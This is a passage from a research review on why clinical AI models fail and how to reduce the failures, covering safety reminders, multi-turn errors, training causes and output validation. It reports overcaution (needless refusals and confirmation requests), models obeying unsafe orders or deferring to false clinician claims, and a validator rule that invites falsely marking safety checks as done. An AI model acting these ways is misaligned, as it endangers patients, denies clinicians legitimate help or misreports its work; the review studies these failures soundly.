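A September 2026 study in *Communications Medicine*, led by the New York health system Mount Sinai, tested whether a brief safety reminder makes models less likely to follow unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the researchers tested 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 601 cases. They wrote 501 as variants of 50 templates and took the other 100 from MIMIC-IV. In each case, the model received an instruction and chose from a list of safe and potentially harmful actions. The reminder encouraged the model to verify or escalate a request that conflicted with safety.

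The models chose a potentially harmful action 16.6% of the time without the reminder and 10.1% with it, a relative reduction of about two fifths, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The researchers varied the framing of the instructions and repeated the runs, producing more than ten million outputs. But these came from only 50 templates and 100 hospital cases, and the results differed between the two groups.

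A model's choice could also change between runs. In 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs, all ten answers fell into the same category. In some of the other groups, the model switched between safe and harmful choices.

The paper describes the work as a proof of concept and does not estimate the risk in hospitals. That caution is warranted because a multiple-choice test lists the safe action as an option, whereas in a real conversation the model would have to come up with the objection itself. The fall in harmful choices also does not show whether the reminder made models question good orders.

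Nakao and Takemoto measured both effects for the 17 models that had violated the principles most often. Their reminder reduced the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. This smaller effect may be partly due to the reminder's vaguer wording, which told the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. The reminder hardly changed how often most models refused harmless instructions, but MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, went from refusing 7.0% of them to 96.3%. A hospital that adds a reminder therefore needs to test it on safe orders as well.

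### Invented findings and false advice

An instruction may look reasonable only because it rests on a false fact. In an earlier Mount Sinai study, researchers gave six models 300 simulated cases that contained invented diseases, laboratory values or clinical signs. Medical Economics (2025) reports that, without safeguards, models repeated or elaborated on the invention in up to 83% of cases. One of the researchers told HIT Consultant (2025) that a one-line warning cut these errors "nearly in half". A model could have recognised the invented diseases and signs as false from its own medical knowledge, but it can discover that a plausible potassium value is wrong only by checking the record.

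*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article partly written at the company Atman Labs, cites a second test with 10,932 questions. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when researchers added a plausible falsehood to the question. Models were most susceptible to falsehoods written in authoritative clinical prose.

This is a particular problem for agents that read hospital notes. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, researchers added one made-up recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), one recommendation was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The nine models tested often repeated such advice. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*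 that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

Standard safety training does not seem to help models much in refusing harmful clinical instructions. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions with deliberately altered treatments or evidence, some potentially hazardous. An LLM judge found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 answers. This may be because models learned to refuse requests that sound harmful, and a false statement in a medical note does not sound harmful.

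### When the clinician's reasoning is wrong

A clinician who shares a mistaken opinion can mislead a model even without giving it an unsafe order. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various reasoning settings, for a total of 21 variants. Each variant first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. They then gave it the case again, adding a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

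The expert version of this reasoning included the correct diagnosis among several possibilities. The misleading version left it out and suggested next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose. The table shows how each version changed the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis.

| | Expert reasoning | Misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | +20.4 points | −5.4 points |
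| Range across variants | +9.2 to +44.2 points | +0.2 to −29.8 points |
| Variants with a significant change | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

Although the average gains from listening to clinicians seem well worth the risk, part of them came from models copying the correct diagnosis from the expert's own list, which tells the clinician little. The losses occur when the clinician has missed the diagnosis and most needs an independent opinion. GPT-4o lost the most, 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 with it, whereas more reasoning made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

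Models also repeated dangerous next steps. Of the misleading suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8%, GPT-5 at high reasoning 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which reduced the average share of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. When three models were told that the clinician was uncertain, they regained the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning.

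A model that never changes its answer would also be unsafe. When clinicians in the simulation argued with the models over several messages, some models gave in easily and others held rigidly to their answers. Misleading arguments could sway even models that were otherwise resistant. A safe model should change its answer when the clinician offers new evidence, and otherwise say that it disagrees.

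### Needless refusals and questions

Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals by four proprietary models in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 0.44% overall and 2.00% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Refusals are more common when a model controls equipment. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their harmful instructions as a harmless one, and the 72 models refused 11.9% of these on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3%. Across all the models, those that resisted harmful instructions did not refuse more harmless ones. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Each family had only seven models, so this trade-off is uncertain. The models were also overcautious more often than these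 rates show, because the researchers did not count unnecessary requests for human confirmation as refusals.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a general audit of language models, found that a model can look well balanced on one benchmark and refuse too much on another. Some models refused harmless requests because the wording resembled that of harmful ones. A general benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in medicine, where overdoses and bleeding are everyday subjects. The audit's two LLM judges agreed closely about needless refusals but much less about borderline harmful answers. The robot test used a single judge, so its violation rates are less certain than its refusal rates.

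Training may make models less likely to follow harmful instructions without making them more likely to refuse legitimate ones. In Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, researchers trained two models to reject 99% to 100% of requests for medical misinformation. The models still performed well on ten knowledge tests, such as medical board exams. This is encouraging, but an exam does not show whether a model would refuse a legitimate order on a ward.

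On real patient records, models more often give a firm answer without enough evidence than withhold one the record supports. The 16 systems in *CliniCARE-Bench* could answer yes or no, or say that the evidence was missing or ambiguous. They gave a firm answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases where the record could not settle the question, and needlessly withheld one in 7.3% to 16.5% of cases where it could. For example, thirteen systems gave a definite answer when asked whether doctors had established what triggered confusion in a patient with liver failure, although nobody had tested the fluid in the patient's abdomen for infection.

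When most cases are clear, a system can make more needless deferrals than unjustified answers. Suppose the patient record has enough information to decide 90 of 100 cases. If a system answers 40% of the unclear cases when it should defer, and needlessly defers 12% of the clear ones, it will give four unjustified answers and pass about 17 cases to a clinician, 11 of them unnecessarily. Reviewing those 11 takes time away from other patients, and a clinician who sees mostly needless questions may start to approve them without reading. In an emergency, waiting for an unnecessary confirmation can harm the patient.

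## Why do these failures happen?

The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others. Researchers have tested some explanations by changing a model's training, or the order in which it received a case, and measuring the effect. They have inferred others from how models behave. Many of the best experiments come from outside medicine.

### Instruction tuning and medical training

A newly trained language model only continues text. Given a patient's record and a request for a list of diagnoses, it may write more of the record or add another question, because real documents often continue that way. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. Developers usually then add preference training, which makes the model favour the kinds of reply that people or other models rate highly, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check.

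Training a model on more medical text does not replace instruction tuning. *CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) asked models to list the discharge diagnoses for about 1,000 hospital stays, with an average of 13 diagnoses per stay. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a model's diagnoses that were correct with the share of the patient's diagnoses that the model found.

| Starting model | No further training | Medical versions | General instruction-tuned version |
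|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 4.1 | 9.2 (Meditron), 7.4 (Asclepius) | 23.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15.6 | 17.8 (OpenBioLLM) | 28.4 |

The medical models did only slightly better than the models they were built from, and far worse than the general ones. Asclepius and OpenBioLLM had already been trained on medical questions or instructions, so a narrow set of examples was apparently not enough. This evidence is clinical, but it compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The outputs do support the explanation, however. Flan-T5 XL, an older Google model, found only 3.6% of the diagnoses and often named a single disease when the prompt asked for a list.

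*CLIBENCH* requires only one reply per task, whereas a diagnostic agent must follow the format at every step and use each result. These demands probably explain why Meditron and Clinical Camel produced nonsense in the full task of the 2024 hospital study.

Medical training doesn't have to damage instruction following. ByteDance also trained its medical model *MedXIAOHE* to follow instructions, and reports that it scored 78.7% on *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a general test of instructions with several constraints. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 78.6%.

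### Learning the test's own rules

Instruction tuning can also be too narrow. IFEval, the most popular test of precise instruction following, has only 25 types of constraint, and developers have generated training data from the same types. Many leading models score above 80% on IFEval. But when Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types for a test called IFBench, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that the models had overfitted to the familiar constraints and had not learned to follow constraints in general.

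The new constraints may simply be harder, since one of them requires two statements for every question. A training experiment gives firmer support. Models trained on one range of numbers and tested on another (for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences, then 1 to 20) consistently scored lower than models trained on the tested range.

The experiment was not specific to medicine, and it tested models from 2025 or earlier. But a model is unlikely to have been trained on a hospital's own order format, so a high score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that the model will follow that format.

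### Early guesses in long conversations

For each word it writes, a model gives a weight to every earlier part of the conversation, a process called attention. In the standard design, the weights add up to a fixed total, so an instruction at the top can lose weight as notes, results and replies are added, although a model can learn to keep giving it enough. When Ye and colleagues trained models to follow instructions better, most of the improvement came from changes to the attention parts of the network, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

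Long inputs cause some of these failures. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building web pages over many turns. Cutting the text Claude 4 Sonnet could see from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 raised one of its scores from 42.0 to 47.8. It scored 76.1 when it received the whole request in a single message, so most of the loss had a cause other than length.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of spreading a task over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, captions and summaries, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours. The split version mentions the melting last, and a model that answers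 before then will get three hours.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across messages than when the model received it all at once. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as one bulleted list, so splitting had not removed important information. Performance declined even when the instruction was split across only two messages. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

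Conversation mainly made the models less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). In conversation, scores on good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that handles a long consultation well once may therefore fail badly on the next attempt.

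The researchers identified four behaviors behind the decline. Models answer before they have the details they need, rely too much on their own earlier answers, give too little weight to the middle of the conversation, and write long replies that introduce more assumptions. Their early guesses then stay in the conversation alongside the facts the user supplied.

One experiment helps separate the effect of losing information from the effect of earlier bad guesses. GPT-4o averaged 59.1% on four of the tasks when the user gave the information in pieces over several turns, 76.6% when the user also repeated every piece at the end, and 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one list with no earlier conversation. Repeating the facts recovered about half of the loss, and the old conversation, including the model's own attempts, probably accounts for much of the rest.

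### Newer models and changed instructions

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the decline shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

A user may also propose a change and then withdraw it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 similar tasks and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message, 55.4% when it was split across several messages, and 47.4% when the user also proposed and withdrew a change. About 60% of the new errors after a withdrawn proposal contained the rejected content. In a hospital, the equivalent would be an agent ordering a dose that the doctor had mentioned but decided against.

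The drop to 55.4% may be partly an artefact of the scoring, which counts only the final reply. On tool calls spread over several messages, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 55.8% and beat every newer model, including Claude Sonnet 5 at 51.0%. A stronger model might have lost marks because it had already made some of the calls and did not repeat them in the final reply. The comparison between withdrawn proposals and uninterrupted conversations is more reliable because both are scored the same way.

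Training data seems to be part of the cause. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) note in *TurnWise* that open training recipes consist mainly of single exchanges. They had a judge compare a model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request alone. A win rate of 50% for the first answer would mean that the conversation did no harm. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to the training data of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, raised its win rate from 30.1% to 42.9%.

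*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait for all the details before answering, and then to match the answers they gave when the details came in a single message. On arithmetic, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. They evidently already had the ability but had not been using it in conversation.

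### Answering too soon in medical cases

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest clinical counterpart. It split 1,035 cases from medical question sets into pieces and gave them to 11 models in two ways. In one, the model saw the question and answer options first, was instructed to wait until it had enough information, and could change its answer later. In the other, the question came only after all the evidence. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from MedQA, excluding cases in which a model never answered.

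| Model | Everything at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% |

The models gave more than 55% of their first answers within the first two turns, despite the instruction to wait. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, with no information about the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 3.7% of cases. Because the evidence was the same in both versions, the experiment shows that most of the errors came from answering early rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

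An early assumption doesn't always persist. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected most of their early mistakes once they had all the evidence, though Qwen2.5-3B got worse. The cases supplied the missing facts automatically and offered a list of answers, which makes correction easier than in OncoRounds, where many early errors persisted. An autonomous agent may also act on its first answer before the correcting evidence arrives.

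Laboratory results seemed to prompt early answers. When they came in the second turn, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately in 75.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they came in the fifth turn and 8.3% in the tenth. The difference overstates the effect, because by the later turns the model had often already given its first answer.

Less controlled studies found effects in the same direction. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, although follow-up questions may be harder. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models were 13 to 39 points less accurate when they had to question the patient than when they received a standard record. Ending the questioning too early can't be the whole explanation for this gap, because Kimi-K2.5 obtained only 14% of the available information and was still the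 most accurate, at 42%, while HuatuoGPT obtained 37% and scored 36%.

### Rewards for answering

Preference training may teach models to answer too soon. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a request for potassium. One gives a complete order, and the other asks for the latest blood result. The order looks more helpful because the rater never sees the next message, which would show the value of the question. Chen and colleagues also blame standard training for rewarding immediate replies, but they did not test this cause separately.

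There is better evidence that rewarding one quality can damage another. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a model only for obeying constraints, its compliance rose sharply, but its score for general helpfulness fell from 33.5 to 21.3. If someone asks such a model for a recipe that uses no word twice, it tends to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. Neither experiment was specific to clinical tasks.

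The main clinical evidence on decisiveness is the oncology comparison, in which newer, more agentic models committed to treatments too early. The comparison could not isolate the training responsible for this.

Training for short reasoning is a more speculative cause. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have a motive to reward models for reaching the answer in fewer words. That reward would discourage safety checks that rarely change the answer. But the diagnostic agents with extended reasoning ordered fewer tests than those without it, so short reasoning can't be the main reason for incomplete work-ups. A reward for the correct diagnosis alone would explain both patterns, because ordering a test earns nothing extra once the model can guess the disease.

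### The unequal cost of a missed diagnosis

Pretraining teaches a model to continue the most probable text, and preference training teaches it to be helpful and agreeable. Sivanathan and colleagues, writing about patients who describe their symptoms directly to a model, argue that neither kind of training accounts for how much worse it is to miss a dangerous disease than to order an unnecessary scan.

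A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a headache comes from a brain haemorrhage, *M* the harm of missing it, and *S* the harm and cost of a scan. Scanning is the better choice if

*p* × *M* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S*/*M*

If a missed haemorrhage is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a patient should have a scan whenever the probability of haemorrhage exceeds 0.1%. A model that always names the most likely cause would be right for nearly all patients just above that threshold, but it would be dangerous because it would miss the few who have a haemorrhage.

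The argument also covers details that patients leave out. In the article's example, a 41-year-old woman reports a headache but doesn't mention that it was the worst of her life and peaked within seconds. The model never asks about this, suggests a tension headache or migraine, and recommends routine follow-up. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The share of cases in which models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8% as the history was cut from complete to 20% complete.

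These results show that models handle missing information badly, but they don't show that the training objective is the cause. All the models Fang and colleagues tested learned to predict text, yet in nine-turn cases Med42-v2-70B first answered in turn 1.0 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in turn 6.5. Something other than text prediction must explain the difference, most likely later training. Later training can also reward caution directly, for example by penalising a missed haemorrhage much more than an unnecessary scan. *Found in Conversation* shows that even small models can learn to wait before answering.

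Sivanathan and colleagues concede part of this. They cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which agents that conducted a systematic symptom interview before diagnosing did better than agents that let the user lead. They describe such questioning as a deliberate policy added to the model, but whether the caution comes from training or from the surrounding system matters little to a patient. Their stronger point is that someone has to build it in and test it on rare, dangerous cases. A model can also wait without weighing the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave an answer in 22% of the nine-turn cases, and MedGemma-27B never did in 47%, which could delay treatment.

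Eight of the article's 13 authors are affiliated with Atman Labs, a company in the field, and the article declares no conflict of interest. The affiliation is a reason to rely more on the studies the article cites than on its general conclusion, though it doesn't refute the argument.

### Instructions that are hard to follow

Poorly written instructions contribute to some failures. The clinical evidence for this is mostly individual cases, such as the final-round prompt in OncoRounds and the ambiguous referral instruction in PhysicianBench.

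Overlong instructions have been studied more systematically, though outside medicine. Ye and colleagues tested 18 models on instructions with different numbers of constraints. On average, the models satisfied the whole instruction 80.8% of the time when it had one type of constraint, such as length or format, and 36.8% of the time when it had four. Much of this decline is expected, because a model that independently satisfied each type 80.8% of the time would satisfy all four about 43% of the time (0.808^4). The remaining gap suggests that the constraints also interfere with one another or that some types are harder.

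The way instructions are presented also affects how often models follow them. GPT-4o followed 70.5% of the instructions that came with worked examples, 62.5% of those that listed the constraints as separate points, and 59.0% of those that included them in running prose. Most of the other models also did worst with prose, although the two Gemini models did slightly better with prose than with a list.

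Outdated material in a prompt can make a model less accurate, even if the model is told to ignore it. In Chen and colleagues' tests of changed requests, adding a proposal and its rejection to a single, complete message lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%. A hospital that updates a protocol should therefore delete the old rule from the prompt instead of leaving it there with a note that it no longer applies.

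A hospital can test whether the wording of an instruction caused a failure by rewriting it and running the same cases again. If the failure disappears, the original wording was at least part of the cause.

### Which failures should shrink

Better models will not reduce all of these failures equally, because some depend on general ability and others on what developers choose to reward.

| Failure | Most likely causes | Expected effect of better models |
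|---|---|---|
| Malformed requests and tool hallucinations | Too little or too narrow instruction tuning | Should keep shrinking, especially in formats that models have practised |
| Forgotten or outdated instructions | Training on single exchanges, long inputs, earlier guesses left in the conversation | Should shrink, but more slowly |
| Premature closure and procedural omissions | Rewards for a quick or correct answer, with none for the steps | Should shrink only if training also rewards asking and checking |
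| Obeying unsafe orders | Training to be helpful and agreeable, lost patient details | Better memory should help, but a more obedient model could be worse |
| Misread ambiguous instructions | Unclear or conflicting wording | Models may learn to ask more often, but cannot know what the author meant |

The forecast for format errors is the most certain, because they have already become much rarer since 2024 and software can check for them automatically during training. Skipped steps are harder to predict. A developer can use a short answer key to reward correct diagnoses, but rewarding a proper work-up requires someone to specify which steps each patient needed. The guideline tests show that this is difficult even for researchers.

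## What reduces the failures, and by how much?

Software can prevent most format errors, even in small models. Skipped steps and poorly chosen tests are harder to fix. Training and stored experience have made agents more accurate on real patient records. But elaborate prompts help with some tasks and hurt with others, and adding agents often makes the stated reasoning less reliable.

### Removing tokens that would break the form

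A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Constrained decoding intervenes before the pick. It needs a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and values that an output may contain. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describe the same basic loop:

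1. The software works out from the text so far which part of the schema comes next.
2. It lists every token that could legally follow. This list is called a mask.
3. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again, until the output is complete.

The remaining tokens keep their relative odds, because the software divides each one's probability by their total.

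Suppose a model is ordering a laboratory test for a patient who may have pancreatitis, and the catalogue contains lipase (a pancreatic enzyme), creatinine and troponin (a marker of heart damage). For simplicity, each name is one token. Without the mask, the model would write "enzymes" with a probability of 70%, "troponin" with 20% and "lipase" with 10%. The mask removes "enzymes" because it isn't in the catalogue, which raises the probability of troponin to two thirds and lipase to one third. The order is now certain to be valid, but it is more likely to request the heart test than the pancreatic one.

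The mask made this error silent. Without it, "enzymes" would have triggered an error message, and the model could have tried again. Adding an entry such as "other test" to the schema reduces this risk by giving the model a valid option when nothing in the catalogue fits.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured both effects on 14 non-clinical tasks with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The models produced valid output for 11 to 14 of the tasks without constraints and for all 14 with them. Content also improved. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose from 0.77 to 0.99, while the unconstrained 3B version scored 0.78. When extracting data from a receipt without constraints, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98". The constraints forced them to write numbers, which were correct.

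One task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under one form of constraint, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Qwen3 0.6B made only the search, with or without constraints. The schema allowed this because it required only one call. A stricter schema could have required two, but a hospital can't always know in advance how many orders a patient needs.

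The schema also has to be specific. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcing the exact schema worked much better than enforcing only the general rules of JSON, a common format for structured data, although its conversion script failed on some schemas. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on converting hospital notes into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. The full system produced valid records 96% of the time, and 56% without the schema constraint. Its most common remaining error was missing something in the note, typically a rare abbreviation.

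### Checking the output and trying again

A validator is a program that inspects a finished output and can apply rules that are awkward to build into a mask, such as a ban on contradictions between two fields. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested a validator on 320 constructed clinical scenarios with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The program checks each field's presence, data type, permitted values, code pattern and numerical range. If it finds an error, it sends the model a new prompt that names the field and the broken rule. After three unsuccessful repairs, the case counts as a failure, and Shen proposes passing it to a person.

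The first outputs complied with the schema in 89.0% of 960 runs, even though the prompt stated the rules and gave two examples. Repair raised this to 99.0%, and the third attempt fixed nothing further. Of the 106 faulty outputs, 102 had a value in the wrong notation or outside the permitted list. For example, models wrote "BD" for twice a day where the schema required "BID", or "CPT_74140" for the procedure code 74140.

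Shen did not test whether the diagnoses and treatments were right. The validator doesn't look up codes, so an invented diagnosis code passes if it has the right pattern.

One of the rules could do harm. The output must include flags for whether the model has checked allergies and drug interactions, and the validator accepts only "true". If the model skipped a check and correctly set the flag to "false", it would receive an error message, and the easiest correction would be to change the flag to "true" without doing the check. It would be safer for the software to set these flags from the log of tool calls.

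### Automatic checks or longer prompts

Schwethelm and colleagues used constrained output, validators and retries to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into the structured data behind their diagnostic benchmark. They also added instructions to prevent errors. Some were necessary to settle ambiguous cases, but each new rule gave the model more to consider and made it more likely to apply an exception where it didn't belong. Reasoning models in particular second-guessed simple cases. Ordinary code handled predictable errors, such as malformed dates, impossible values and wrong data types, more reliably than very specific prompts did.

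This lesson comes from one large project, and the researchers did not publish a controlled comparison. But it is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models satisfy an instruction in full less often as the number of constraints grows.

Three doctors then reviewed samples of the output, making 13,744 judgements about individual items. They found 231 omissions, 157 incorrect attributes, 42 changes of meaning, 14 fabrications and 10 passages with the wrong boundaries. In one case, the model had recorded a single dose of furosemide, a diuretic, as a daily dose. In another, it had left a patient's insulin off the medication list. Both records fit the schema. About half of the errors that survived validation were omissions, which a program can detect only with information about what should be there.

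### Prompts that help one task and hurt another

A better prompt might still improve a model's choice of tests. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) studied this in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case has up to five tasks: listing possible diagnoses, choosing immediate steps, choosing tests, naming the final diagnosis and recommending treatment. The models picked from a list of options and received the correct answers to all earlier tasks.

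The researchers compared a basic prompt with MedPrompt, a method that shows the model worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and combines its answers across several orderings of the answer options. They left the final diagnosis out of this comparison, which the models almost always got right with the basic prompt.

MedPrompt helped most with choosing tests, where the models had been weakest. With examples similar to the case, GPT-4o's score rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5. But GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and most of the models also did worse on treatment. Similar examples did not consistently work better than random ones.

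Few of the differences were statistically significant, and about 30% of the cases served as examples, which left roughly 25 for testing. The main score is the share of correct options that the model selected, so a prompt that makes a model select more options can raise the score without improving the model's judgement. The study's conclusion that no prompt suits every task is still well supported, because a single large decline is enough to show that the method doesn't always help. Filtering out normal results also helped some of the 2024 models and hurt others, and the effect of safety reminders varied with the model and the wording.

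### Training an agent to choose tests

In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the same hospital records that Hager and colleagues used. Their system, LA-CDM, gives the model two roles. The hypothesis agent names the most likely diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads both and either requests a test or commits to a diagnosis.

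The researchers train the hypothesis agent on many incomplete sets of findings, each paired with the correct diagnosis, and reward it for stating its confidence accurately. They reward the decision agent for a correct final diagnosis, penalise it for a wrong one or a broken output format, and subtract the cost of the tests it ordered from its reward.

The confidence reward works like a bet. If the agent states a confidence *c* (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), it receives log(*c*) when it is right and log(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

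*p* × log(*c*) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *c*)

which is highest when *c* = *p*. For example, an agent that is right 60% of the time averages −0.67 if it states 60% and −0.98 if it states 90%. Exaggerating therefore costs it reward. After training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 6.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

The table compares LA-CDM with other systems on patients from the 2024 dataset.

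| System | Mean accuracy | Mean cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, the best 2024 model | 54.9% | |
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Untrained agent with a standard reason-then-act prompt | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| LA-CDM after training | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Same model, trained to diagnose from all available results | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Training improved LA-CDM by 16.8 points, but part of that gain only made up for the untrained version doing worse than an ordinary prompt. The trained version's 6.4-point lead over that prompt is the better measure of what the whole method adds. The comparison with OASST is even less direct, because the newer systems were given lists of the four possible diseases and the available tests.

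The results do not show how much the format penalty reduced format errors. The reward also gives no credit for completing the tests a guideline requires, and its cost term discourages testing. Adding that term cut spending by 9% and accuracy by one point. The agent often chose sensible tests, such as ultrasound in 64.9% of cases of suspected gallbladder inflammation. But it learned from records of only the tests doctors had ordered, so it could learn to skip some of those tests but not whether a different test would have been better.

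### Learning from stored cases

A model can also improve without further training. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* describes DxEvolve, an agent that writes a short note after each practice case. The note records the pattern of symptoms, which tests to order, what to conclude from them, and any lesson from a mistake. The agent can look up relevant notes when a similar patient arrives. Clinicians can inspect, correct or delete the notes.

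On 400 patients from the same dataset, DxEvolve was on average 11.2% more accurate than the 2024 framework running the same models. It was 9.1% more accurate than a version of itself without notes, so the notes accounted for most of the gain. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first 1,000 practice cases, and the next 1,000 added only 0.9%. When the notes corrected an error, the agent had drawn unusually often on notes from earlier failures.

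With its best model, DxEvolve correctly diagnosed 90.4% of the 80 patients used to compare it with doctors. The doctors correctly diagnosed 88.8%, a difference of little more than one patient. They had received all the findings at once, while the agent had to request them.

DxEvolve also addresses the skipped steps more directly than LA-CDM does. Its agreement with the investigations in the patient's record averaged 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for the 2024 framework. It scored higher on a guideline measure that checks for an early physical examination, the required categories of blood test and a suitable first scan.

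The notes also helped on records from a Chinese hospital. For diseases that the notes covered, DxEvolve was 10.2% more accurate than the 2024 framework and 5% more accurate than the same system without notes. The method depends on knowing the correct diagnosis for each practice case, so a hospital that used unconfirmed diagnoses could store mistakes as advice.

### Turning guidelines into rules

Training and notes make the right step more likely but don't guarantee it. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) translates guidelines into rules that a program can evaluate. Each rule in its system, VerClin, has conditions that trigger it and exclusions that prevent it from applying. A language model converts the conversation into separate claims about the patient, and the program marks each condition as supported,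 contradicted, both or unknown.

The distinction between contradicted and unknown matters because a missing finding is different from a normal one. In the paper's example, a man has chest tightness, mild breathlessness and a sore calf after a 13-hour flight, and his first troponin result is normal. That result doesn't contradict the signs of a possible blood clot in the lungs, so the rule for clots still applies, and VerClin places high-risk advice near the top of the answering model's input. A model that weighs all the findings together might send him home.

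Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 plus the five most relevant guideline passages.

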